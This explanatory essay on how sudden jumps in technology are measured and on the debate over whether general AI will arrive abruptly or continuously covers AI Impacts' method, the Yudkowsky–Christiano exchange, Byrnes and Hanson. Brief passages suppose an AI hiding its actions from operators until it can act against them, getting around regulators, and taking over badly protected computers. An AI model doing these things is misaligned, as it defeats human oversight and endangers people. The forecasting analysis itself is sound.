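# Sudden jumps in technology, from machine translation to general AI

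## What counts as a jump and how its size is measured

Most technologies improve in small steps over many years, but a few have improved a lot in a single step. Google Translate seemed to do so in November 2016, when Google began translating between English and eight other languages with a neural network that takes in whole sentences. The earlier software pieced together fragments. Google claimed in its announcement, *Found in translation*, that the service had improved more "in a single leap" than in the previous ten years combined.

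This was sudden for people who used the service but much less so for researchers, because neural translation had been producing exciting results for a few years, as Google acknowledged in the same post. Whether a change counts as sudden depends on what one measures and which earlier results one compares it with.

The debate about the future of AI has the same difficulty. Some researchers expect AI to go from modest to overwhelming ability in one step, with little warning. Others expect progress that people can follow and extrapolate, even if it becomes very fast. Both groups cite the history of technology, but that history only helps once "jump" has a definition that people can apply to dates and numbers.

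### The terms

A *measure* is a number that tracks how well a technology does a particular thing, such as the speed of the fastest ship or the cost per watt of a solar panel. The *trend* is the path that the best value of this number has followed so far, together with a rule for extending it. A *jump*, or discontinuity, is a single step that puts the measure far ahead of the trend. Its size is the number of extra years the trend would have taken to reach the same value.

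Grace (2020) wrote *Discontinuous progress in history* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI. Many historical records are so patchy that a departure from the best-guess trend means little, so she separates out the *robust discontinuities*, which she judges to lie clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. A *change of growth rate* is a lasting switch to faster or slower progress, which may or may not begin with a jump.

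*General AI* means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some definitions are stricter. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines "Exceptional AGI" as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Modellers choose different start and end points, so two predictions of a three-year takeoff may describe different events. The economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which the DeepMind paper discusses, starts earlier, when AI could automate 20% of human cognitive labour, and ends at about 100%. Its median estimate for the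 time between the two is three years.

### Sizing a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out a simple procedure. The researcher first decides whether the past record looks more like a straight line, which adds the same amount every year, or an exponential, which adds the same percentage. The past rate is the average between the first and last points of the relevant stretch of data. The researcher then works out how many years of progress at that rate the new step represents, and subtracts the years that actually passed:

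$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past gain per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

When the trend is exponential, the numerator in the same formula is the number of doublings from the last value to the new one, and the denominator is the number of doublings per year.

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new device now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old pace but took five, so the size of the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years or more as a substantial discontinuity and one of a hundred years or more as a large one. Because the formula subtracts the time that actually passed, it gives zero if a measure stands still for a century and then makes up exactly the progress expected over that century.

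Explosives show how much the measured size of a jump depends on the first decision, whether to extrapolate past progress as a line or an exponential. The usual measure is the relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that would do the same work as one unit mass of the explosive. On Grace's figures, it rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. The values in the table are calculated from these rounded figures and leave out the few years between the last conventional record and the bomb, which make no difference at this scale.

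| Trend assumed | Past rate | Step in 1945 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 doublings per 1,000 years | 11.1 doublings | about 5,600 years |
| Straight line | 1.5 units per 1,000 years | 4,498 units | about 3,000,000 years |

Both rows describe the same bomb, but the two answers differ by a factor of more than five hundred. On an exponential trend, going from 2 to 4 takes no longer than going from 0.5 to 1. On a straight line, each additional unit of explosive power takes equally long, so a two-thousandfold increase appears to require an extremely long time. Both figures depend on the assumed trend, so a statement such as "thousands of years of progress at once" has no meaning until one knows which trend was used.

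The details of the data also matter, though less. In an early post, Grace (2015) put the step at about 6,000 years "measured in doublings" and warned that a linear trend would give a far more extreme figure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives around 7,000 years on an exponential trend, and more than 3,000 if gunpowder, the earliest point, is dropped. All of these figures are so far above the hundred-year mark that the jump would count under any choice of trend.

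In closer cases, whether something counts as a jump depends on which curve is used to extend the past trend. The SS Great Eastern, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was around 400 years ahead of the trend in British warship sizes if that trend is extended as a line or an exponential. But warship growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens without limit as it nears a certain date. Grace found that the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. When the record is ambiguous, AI Impacts leans towards an exponential, which usually gives a smaller jump than a line, but its researchers do not generally look for better-fitting curves.

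The same problem arises with AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans, and extends the trend as an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data, one for the underlying models and one for the later technique of training them to reason, and forecasts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough of similar size. The fit rests on a limited number of models. Even so, it shows that a new system could fall exactly on METR's trend and still count as a large jump relative to the paper's forecast.

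### Calendar time, inputs and growth rates

People who say that AI will "jump" may mean that it will improve a lot in a short time, that it will improve a lot from a small increase in resources, or only that it will start to improve faster. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Suppose that a system gains one point of ability for every tenfold increase in computing power, and that a company that used to take three years to make such an increase makes two in one year. A graph of ability against time then shows a sharp step, even though ability still rises in the same straight line when plotted against tenfold increases in computing power. Anyone who knew how much computing power the company was about to use could have predicted the step, but a government that tracked only ability over time would have had no warning.

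*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on this distinction. Its "approximate continuity assumption" is that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption still allows large jumps in calendar time. According to the paper, there is a significant chance of one if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research, because automated research effort would then surge, and capability with it. A footnote adds that a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to the inputs would also count as a jump.

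The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how the pieces fit together. Capability $F$ runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists across the board, and it advances at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $K$ is the total stock of computing power, $x$ is the share of it used for capability research, and $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research at the current level of AI. With $\varepsilon$ at one half, four times the research computing power only doubles the pace. In the paper's calibration, the stock of computing power doubles every six months, so this growth alone doubles the pace every year if the research share stays the same. $\phi$ also grows tenfold between the two milestones, because better AI makes research more productive. $F$ passes through every value between 0 and 1, but it can do so quickly.

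Whether such a process stays "on trend" relative to inputs depends on what counts as an input. DeepMind's paper counts the work of automated researchers as research effort, so a surge in that work is a surge in inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds computing power and human labour fixed, and uses "software-driven intelligence explosion" to mean a self-sustaining acceleration that happens anyway. The same burst of AI-led research would therefore be smooth progress by DeepMind's accounting and an explosion by Tadepalli's. The choice of input also matters for nuclear weapons. The United States spent roughly 1% of its 1943 GDP on them over a few years, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, so a graph of explosive power against spending would look different from a graph against time.

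A change in growth rate differs from a jump because it concerns what happens afterwards. Explosives had both a jump and faster growth. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) notes that after the jump to 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945, the ratio reached 5 million by 1960. Based on these rounded figures, that is about ten further doublings in fifteen years, or one every year and a half, whereas a doubling had previously taken about five centuries. Land speed records grew faster without a large jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, according to AI Impacts (2015), but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the straight line through all the earlier ones.

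Changes in growth rate are hard to establish while they are happening. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, into one capability score per model. It found that the score of the leading models rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the paper's twofold threshold for an acceleration. When run on simulated data with no acceleration, the paper's detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. However, METR's separate record of task lengths had shown a similar acceleration in 2024, which gives the result more support than the false alarm rate alone suggests.

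*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, finds a sharper break in December 2025, with the model GPT-5.2. Its main measure, a "compute multiplier", doubled every 14.0 months before the break and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The break also appears when the multiplier is plotted against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score built with the method of Ho and colleagues, instead of the date, so a general speed-up in AI cannot by itself explain it.

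### Why progress can look more sudden than it was

A short record makes surprises cheap. When AI Impacts examined AlexNet, a neural network that did strikingly well in an image-recognition contest, its researchers had two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the margin of error is in such cases. They treated the cost of each of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost falls by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If one estimates the trend from $m$ yearly changes and forecasts $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of a yearly shock, is

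$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The term $\tau$ accounts for future shocks, $\tau^2/m$ for error in the estimated trend, and the fraction in front for error in the estimated size of the shocks. Ten years ahead, the typical error is nearly eight yearly shocks with five years of data, and under four with thirty (calculated from the formula). In Farmer and Lafond's sample, a technology whose cost fell by about 10% a year also had yearly shocks of about 10%, so one shock was worth about a year of progress. For such a technology, a forecaster with five years of data should expect to miss by nearly eight years of progress over a decade, so a "jump" of ten years' progress would be barely remarkable. Farmer and Lafond found real breaks in some trends, but the breaks were not frequent or large enough to make forecasting useless.

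Gaps in the record have a similar effect. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like a jump of more than a thousand years, but AI Impacts suspects this may only reflect missing information about other early machines.

The choice of measure leaves even more room for error, since almost any technology will have jumped on some measure if one tries enough of them. AI Impacts gives the deliberately trivial example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one street, which leap when a household there discovers a cheap grocery store. Serious measures can also conflict. The atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but it may have been no advance at all in energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development, against roughly $10,400 for a ton of actual TNT. The evidence on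 cost is weak, but it is enough to show that anyone who says explosives jumped in 1945 needs to say on which measure. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was also a huge advance only on some measures, since it sped up short messages but a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

AI benchmarks inherently tend to exaggerate jumps in capability. In Ho and colleagues' model, a system's score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Scores stay near the floor while systems are too weak, rise quickly as capability approaches the benchmark's difficulty, and flatten near the ceiling. Steady improvement in capability can therefore produce a steep climb on any one test, especially if its questions are similar in difficulty.

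Smooth progress on a measure can also hide an abrupt change in what people can do with the technology. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a trend can stay steady for years without showing the level at which it starts to matter.

Finally, a product release can make gradual progress look sudden. Google wrote in *Higher quality neural translations for a bunch more languages* that people from Brazil to Japan had found Google Translate "suddenly more accurate", but the Associated Press (2016) reported that the new system had taken years of engineering. The public saw none of the intermediate versions. A graph of the service's quality therefore shows all the improvement on the day of release, whereas a graph of the best research systems spreads it over the years of work.

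## The case that general AI will arrive in a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued since the 2000s that general AI will arrive suddenly. In late 2008 he debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog, and they and colleagues later published the exchange as a book. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention made others possible over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected "foom", in which an AI would go from modest ability to far beyond human ability, perhaps within days or weeks.

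Yudkowsky defended the view again in a written debate with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He predicted that the world economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He expected regulation and slow adoption to stop weaker AI systems from changing the economy much before then. Steady economic growth is therefore no evidence against the kind of jump he predicted.

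### Missing insights

In one argument, general intelligence is like a machine with several parts. If each part adds to performance independently, a machine missing one part will be almost as good as the finished one. But if the parts depend on each other, the incomplete machine may be nearly useless, and adding the last part will improve it enormously. Yudkowsky uses the human mind as an example. Chimpanzees already have perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills, and he suggests that adding reflection to these produces a human. An AI developer who found the last part could also immediately run the design on a hundred times as much hardware, which evolution could not do with brains.

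The argument works only if the parts depend on each other in this way. Yudkowsky cites as evidence AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which broke the trend in Go performance even though it contained little that was new. He concludes that a precursor with 95% of a system's technology may have less than 10% of its impact.

The argument also works only if the last part stays undiscovered until the others are in place. Christiano doubts this would happen in a field as well funded as AI, because many people would be looking for any small change with an enormous benefit. Yudkowsky replies that investors often miss the path that turns out to matter. Companies had spent billions on software of all kinds, but no other team of about 15 people with comparable computing power was building anything like AlphaGo. Similarly, someone could spend $1 billion on the right approach to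 general AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He grants that the first route to general AI might instead run through a crowded field in which many small innovations add up, but he objects to treating that as the default.

General AI could be close if it needs only one more discovery like those behind today's language models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the landmark ones, including the transformer (the network design these models use) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. However, modest discoveries a few years apart look more like continuous progress than one large jump, so the argument for a jump holds only if the remaining discovery is unusually powerful.

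### Thresholds

A system can also cross a threshold while all its parts improve smoothly. Yudkowsky often compares general intelligence to the first nuclear reactor, where a slight change turned a reaction that died out into one that sustained itself. He thinks a mind that can learn a limited range of things may need only a small improvement to learn almost anything, including how to build better AI.

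Other thresholds lie in the world around the AI. An AI that can conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would catch the rest. Once it can conceal everything, it can safely act against them. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference while approval takes years, but an AI that could get around the regulators would not have to wait. In these cases an AI's effects could jump even if its ability rose smoothly. The If Anyone Builds It article discussed earlier, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on the same idea.

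Christiano agrees that general ability would be extremely useful, but argues that designers would therefore accept slower, more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, so the first general systems would be weak in other ways. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but denies that it guarantees years between a weak general system and a dangerous one, since developers could give a promising system a hundred times more computing power. The system might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code and doing precise arithmetic.

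### The argument from human evolution

The main evidence for a threshold in intelligence comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of his posts in the debate with Hanson, and expanded it in 2021. It runs as follows:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and the two species still share about 95% of their DNA.
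2. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genetic changes in that time. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a standard primate of human size, but its gross anatomy is still similar to a chimpanzee's.
3. Humans nevertheless went on to invent farming, science and spacecraft. Their ancestors had faced no such tasks, so selection cannot have prepared them for each one separately.
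4. A fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can therefore add a very wide range of abilities at once.
5. AI developers may come across a similar change, and the abilities of their systems would then leap.

Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion in 2008. A few million years leave room for many complex adaptations, so the human advantage could be the sum of a long series of changes. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another post from the debate, he guessed that one improvement had led to the next, starting with the ability to model other individuals, which then helped our ancestors to model themselves. He also noted that evolution cannot build a machine that starts working only when the last gear is added, because each earlier version has to work too. Something else must have changed, and he considered whether it was motivation. If early humans became more curious and used the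 brains they already had differently, AI development would not have to jump at that point.

We also cannot measure the size of this jump with the method in the previous section, because we have no record of our ancestors' problem-solving ability and so no trend to extend. A few million years is short for evolution, but we cannot tell from biology how many months or years of AI research that corresponds to.

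Christiano disputes the last step, from evolution to AI development. In his essay "Takeoff speeds", which Yudkowsky quotes in the 2021 debate, he argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless for building technology because evolution never selected them for it. Traits that evolution selects for change continuously, but other traits can change very quickly as a side effect. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise smoothly. He thinks this difference explains the human case more simply than the theory that intelligence is unlike all other technologies.

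Yudkowsky accepts that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim for general ability. But he thinks Christiano has only given a reason why AI might develop differently, and has not shown that it will develop smoothly. Chimpanzees cannot build a nuclear plant because the work spans many fields their ancestors never encountered, and no species could evolve a separate skill for each. Humans could do it because abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to apply far more widely. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that some designs gain many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

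Both arguments can be right. The human case is good evidence that such designs are possible, but weak evidence about which other useful systems developers will find first. The case for a jump depends mostly on the premise that AI just short of general ability will be much less useful than AI just beyond it. If that premise is false, there would still be a threshold in the design of minds, but people would reach it after years of building increasingly capable and profitable systems.

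Language models count against the premise in its simplest form, since people already use them for a wide range of intellectual work. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as general in a "weirdly shallow" way. He thinks that memorising superficial patterns from far more data than any animal could take in may give such a model broad skills without the deeper ability that humans have. His argument could therefore still be right, but only if that deeper ability is separate from these skills and current methods do not gradually produce it.

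### Stored resources and self-improvement

A better method could run on existing hardware. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that computers already had much more speed than AI researchers knew how to use. A processor ran at about two billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times per second. If researchers worked out how to turn this speed into thought, they could produce a sudden leap. He suspected that unused data had piled up too, because humans make poor use of the experimental results they already have.

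An AI might also obtain a large amount of computing power at once, by renting it or by taking over badly protected computers. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. With 10,000 times as much computing power, he suggests, it might improve itself only ten times faster, so the improvements would still take five years. For a sudden jump, each improvement, running on the extra hardware, would also have to speed up the next. He notes that evolution took about five million years to enlarge our ancestors' brains fivefold, while a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

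This argument was easier to make in 2008, when AI researchers were using very little of the world's computing power. AI companies now train language models in enormous data centres, so hardware alone no longer gives much reason to expect a jump. The argument today depends on a new method that uses the same hardware far more efficiently.

Self-improvement could amplify any of these changes. Yudkowsky expects a further discontinuity once an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do, because it could then redesign itself instead of only adjusting its code. He thinks the process would either fade out or become extremely fast, and that only an unlikely balance of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace humans could follow. Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research gradually before then.

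### A new method that overtakes language models

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes a recent version of the argument that does not depend on self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, to do so. He does not argue for his claim about language models in the post, and most of his other conclusions depend on it.

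His evidence for the second is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into the fairly small human genome. Yet this one design lets people learn to run a company or pilot an unfamiliar robot. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover, and that language models make up for its absence with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

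Byrnes expects the new method to look irrelevant until shortly before it surpasses humans. Language models are useful early because they acquire much of their ability by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It would attract little attention or money until it could do things that language models cannot, and by then, he argues, most of the difficult work would be done. As language models improve, a rival has to do more before anyone notices it, so on his account their steady progress would make the eventual change more abrupt.

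He puts the remaining work, from the first impressive results to superintelligence, at perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. AI-2027, a published scenario of very rapid AI progress, envisages millions of person-years for the same step. The calendar time could be anything from almost zero to two years. Byrnes also guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a system of human ability, so tens of thousands of groups could do it. He explains how his view differs from AI-2027 with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014):

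$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who expect language models to produce a rapid takeoff usually assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated researchers will make optimisation power rise even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone finds the right method, so progress would be fast even if optimisation power stayed the same.

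Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* questioned almost every step of its argument. One denied that a simple core means researchers could quickly reach the finished algorithms. Others doubted that the cortex works so differently from existing neural networks. One pointed out that several competing network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another answered that these designs might share a weakness that a different approach could avoid.

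If language models stall, it is also unclear why their replacement should come soon, since neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's algorithm. One reply in the same discussion is that experiments have become cheap. A training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, roughly $3\times10^{23}$ operations, cost about $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later. Cheaper experiments make it easier to look for a new method but do not show that a simple one exists.

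Byrnes challenges his critics to name a bottleneck that would keep a new method from reaching superintelligence for years after it could do impressive things, and he cannot think of one. But new technologies often run into obstacles that nobody predicted, so his not being able to think of one is weak support for an estimate as low as 30 person-years, which he presents as a guess.

### Precedents and base rates

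Yudkowsky's favourite precedents are cases where something worked for the first time. Besides AlphaGo and nuclear weapons, he mentions the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin, and AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system whose predictions of protein shapes surprised specialists. He asks where, in the year before Bitcoin, one could find a cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

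Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Christiano points out that although the Wright brothers crossed the threshold from not flying to flying, aeroplanes had to become much better before they were important. By then aviation was more like an ordinary industry. He estimates that AlphaGo's leap was equal to a few years of progress, and attributes it to a large laboratory taking on a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. Yudkowsky himself allows that the more interesting cases may be overrepresented in history.

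Supporters of the view argue that counts of past technologies are the wrong evidence. They do not generally claim that jumps are common. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs which suddenly unlock large new capabilities are rare when there is a lot of money to be made, although he lists a few, including wheels on suitcases. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued against relying on past technologies in a follow-up discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. He said that the fact that most shops do not sell books should not make someone entering a bookshop worry that it has none. In his view, it is equally uninformative about machines with human-like general intelligence that steam engines and telescopes did not take over the world, because general intelligence has already done so once. Yudkowsky endorsed the analogy.

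Rohin Shah, another participant, replied that jumps may be rare for a reason nobody has identified yet, and that the same reason may well apply to AI. If one technology in twenty had made such a jump, he would start at about 5% for AI and change the figure only if AI differed from the others in a relevant way. Nuclear weapons would have justified a change because they relied on entirely new physics. He saw no equivalent for AI, because he did not think the human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network. Bensinger's analogy works only if general AI belongs in a category of its own, which is the point in dispute. Shah's approach allows for a jump, but raising the estimate from 5% to Yudkowsky's level of confidence would take strong evidence about intelligence itself.

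### What would count against the view

In 2021, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that could turn out wrong before the end of the world, with limited success. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's programming model Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. He would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI had become "a pretty big deal" but general AI had not arrived. He also didn't expect that a decisive new method would necessarily produce a jump on existing tests, since it might first excel at tasks that few people were measuring. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of one of the discussions, notes that it was hard to find predictions on which the two sides differed.

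Yudkowsky did say that he would see Christiano's forecast as starting to come true if the world economy grew by 10% in a year, clearly because AI had become so widespread. He has also changed his mind on smaller points. In a conversation published as Ngo and Yudkowsky, he accepted that GPT-3's shallow learning was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. A later exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky, records another "iota of evidence" in Christiano's favour. It also discusses EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this result would contradict Christiano if it held up.

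Bensinger said that evidence about computer science and human cognition could change his mind, for instance by showing that general AI is mostly a larger version of current systems. Byrnes's version of the argument is the easiest to test, because he predicts that language models will never do certain things, even with better training and additional software around them. One of his examples is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue without any human intervention. If a language model did that, Byrnes would be wrong about their limits and would lose his main reason for expecting a different method to overtake them.

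## The case that progress will be continuous, even if fast

People who argue against a jump often still expect AI to change the world very quickly. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2021 debate, thinks AI will eventually make the economy grow far faster than it ever has. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that weaker AI will already have transformed the world before that happens.

### Why a weaker version should come first

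For most inventions, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the finished one. If many people want the invention, somebody will probably build the worse version first. Christiano adds that an AI slightly below extreme intelligence would be almost as useful for economic growth and for war. People would therefore see large effects from AI before they saw extreme ones.

Christiano makes an economic argument for continuous progress. If a developer could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because the owner would have had six months of enormous profits. A jump would require investors to have missed that opportunity. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. If one system could reach superintelligence in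 a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have got there first.

The argument depends on competition. Christiano acknowledges that an individual AI project often starts working once its developers add a single trick they had forgotten, but he thinks this rarely happens to the best project in a crowded field, because its developers have already made the easy improvements. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions before AI became powerful enough to end the world. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if investment jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year, or if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research for a long time and then suddenly began.

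Competition can take longer to remove an advantage than Christiano expected. In 2021 he said that Nvidia was selling its graphics processors at a tenfold markup, and Yudkowsky asked how such a lead could last. Christiano answered that the lead had not been worth much, since Nvidia had historically sold few of these chips, and predicted that rivals would reduce the markup. Nvidia instead became the main chip supplier for the AI boom. This shows that heavy investment does not guarantee that competitors will catch up quickly, although a lasting lead is not the same as a jump.

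### Christiano's test

Christiano made a prediction that can be tested against economic statistics. He expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Similarly, he expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. AI Impacts generalized the test to any period of history: before output doubles in $n$ years, it must already have completed a doubling in $4n$ years or less.

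If output doubles in $T$ years, its average growth per year is

$$g = 2^{1/T} - 1$$

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so annual growth, $g$, is a little under 3%. Doubling in four years would require about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if it passes the test, but it could pass with four years of 19% growth followed by a year in which output doubles again, which would quadruple the world economy in five years.

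Christiano also argues that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems matter before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky objects that Christiano is assuming superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they may also expect a smaller impact over the next few years. In his view, a correct graph would show the slow-takeoff curve starting to rise shortly before the fast-takeoff curve peaks, and reaching the same height later.

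World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so the test is unresolved. Either result would be hard to interpret. AI could improve smoothly and still fail the test if regulators kept most AI products off the market until one system became powerful enough to ignore their rules. An economy could also pass the test shortly before a real jump in ability, if modest AI doubled output in four years.

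Christiano is less certain than his role in the debate suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In his February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he estimated a 30% chance of a "hard takeoff".

### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson, who argued for gradual change in the 2008 debate, reached a similar conclusion from economic history. He expected the first human-level AIs to be human brains uploaded and run as software. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that this looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Hanson's argument about growth does not depend on that prediction.

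Hanson (2008), in *Economics of the Singularity*, divided history into eras with very different growth rates. He roughly estimated that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years after industry spread. Farming therefore made growth nearly 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to roughly three weeks to three months.

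Eras like the Industrial Revolution support the gradualist view because no single invention or owner brought about the change, and industrialisation did not happen on a single day. British output over the period looks like a smooth curve. If AI follows this pattern, many organisations will share in the progress and there will be time to react.

People who expect abrupt change can cite the same figures, because someone who extrapolated the farming era's growth rate would have been wrong by a factor of 60. Long-established growth rates can give way to much higher ones, but such changes provide little evidence about whether one AI system will suddenly outclass the rest. The figures also cover only two transitions, and the estimates for early periods are very uncertain.

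Hanson's scenario could still pass Christiano's test. If the economy doubled in four years, then in one year, and then in three months, it would meet the test at every step and reach the slower end of Hanson's range in a little over five years.

### Continuity relative to inputs

Google DeepMind's assumption of "approximate continuity" rules out only large jumps in general ability relative to the inputs, and is not defined in terms of economic output. One reason for the assumption is that general ability draws on many separate skills, so a sudden advance in one would have a limited effect on overall ability.

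The assumption that progress will be continuous supports DeepMind's safety plan. If each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can test their safeguards on existing systems and find mistaken assumptions before those assumptions become dangerous. They can prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave the problems of much stronger systems for later. If capabilities jumped, the safeguards would have to work the first time on a system unlike any that developers had tested.

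Slow adoption could make Christiano's test fail, but it does not count against this assumption. However, the inputs may surge, so a safety team may be able to see every intermediate system and still have only weeks to study each one. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous everywhere, but you wouldn't want to ski down it. In Tom Davidson's model, AI becomes significantly superhuman within a year of the end of the three-year takeoff.

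### Those who expect slow change

Other researchers doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve very fast while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change how they work and people are rightly cautious where mistakes could be dangerous. Electric motors, for example, brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned their buildings and production around them, which took decades.

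On this view, Christiano's test might never give a result, since output need not double in either four years or one. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that institutions will slow the spread of AI. But while Yudkowsky expects a later system to get around those institutions, they expect people to keep control and the outside world to continue limiting how fast AI can learn and act.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) stress that such a rapid transformation has little precedent. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which would require cheap, capable robots and a huge expansion of chip and power production as well as better software. They list ten necessary conditions, including that war and regulation do not derail progress, and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier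 ones hold. Multiplying these estimates gives a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

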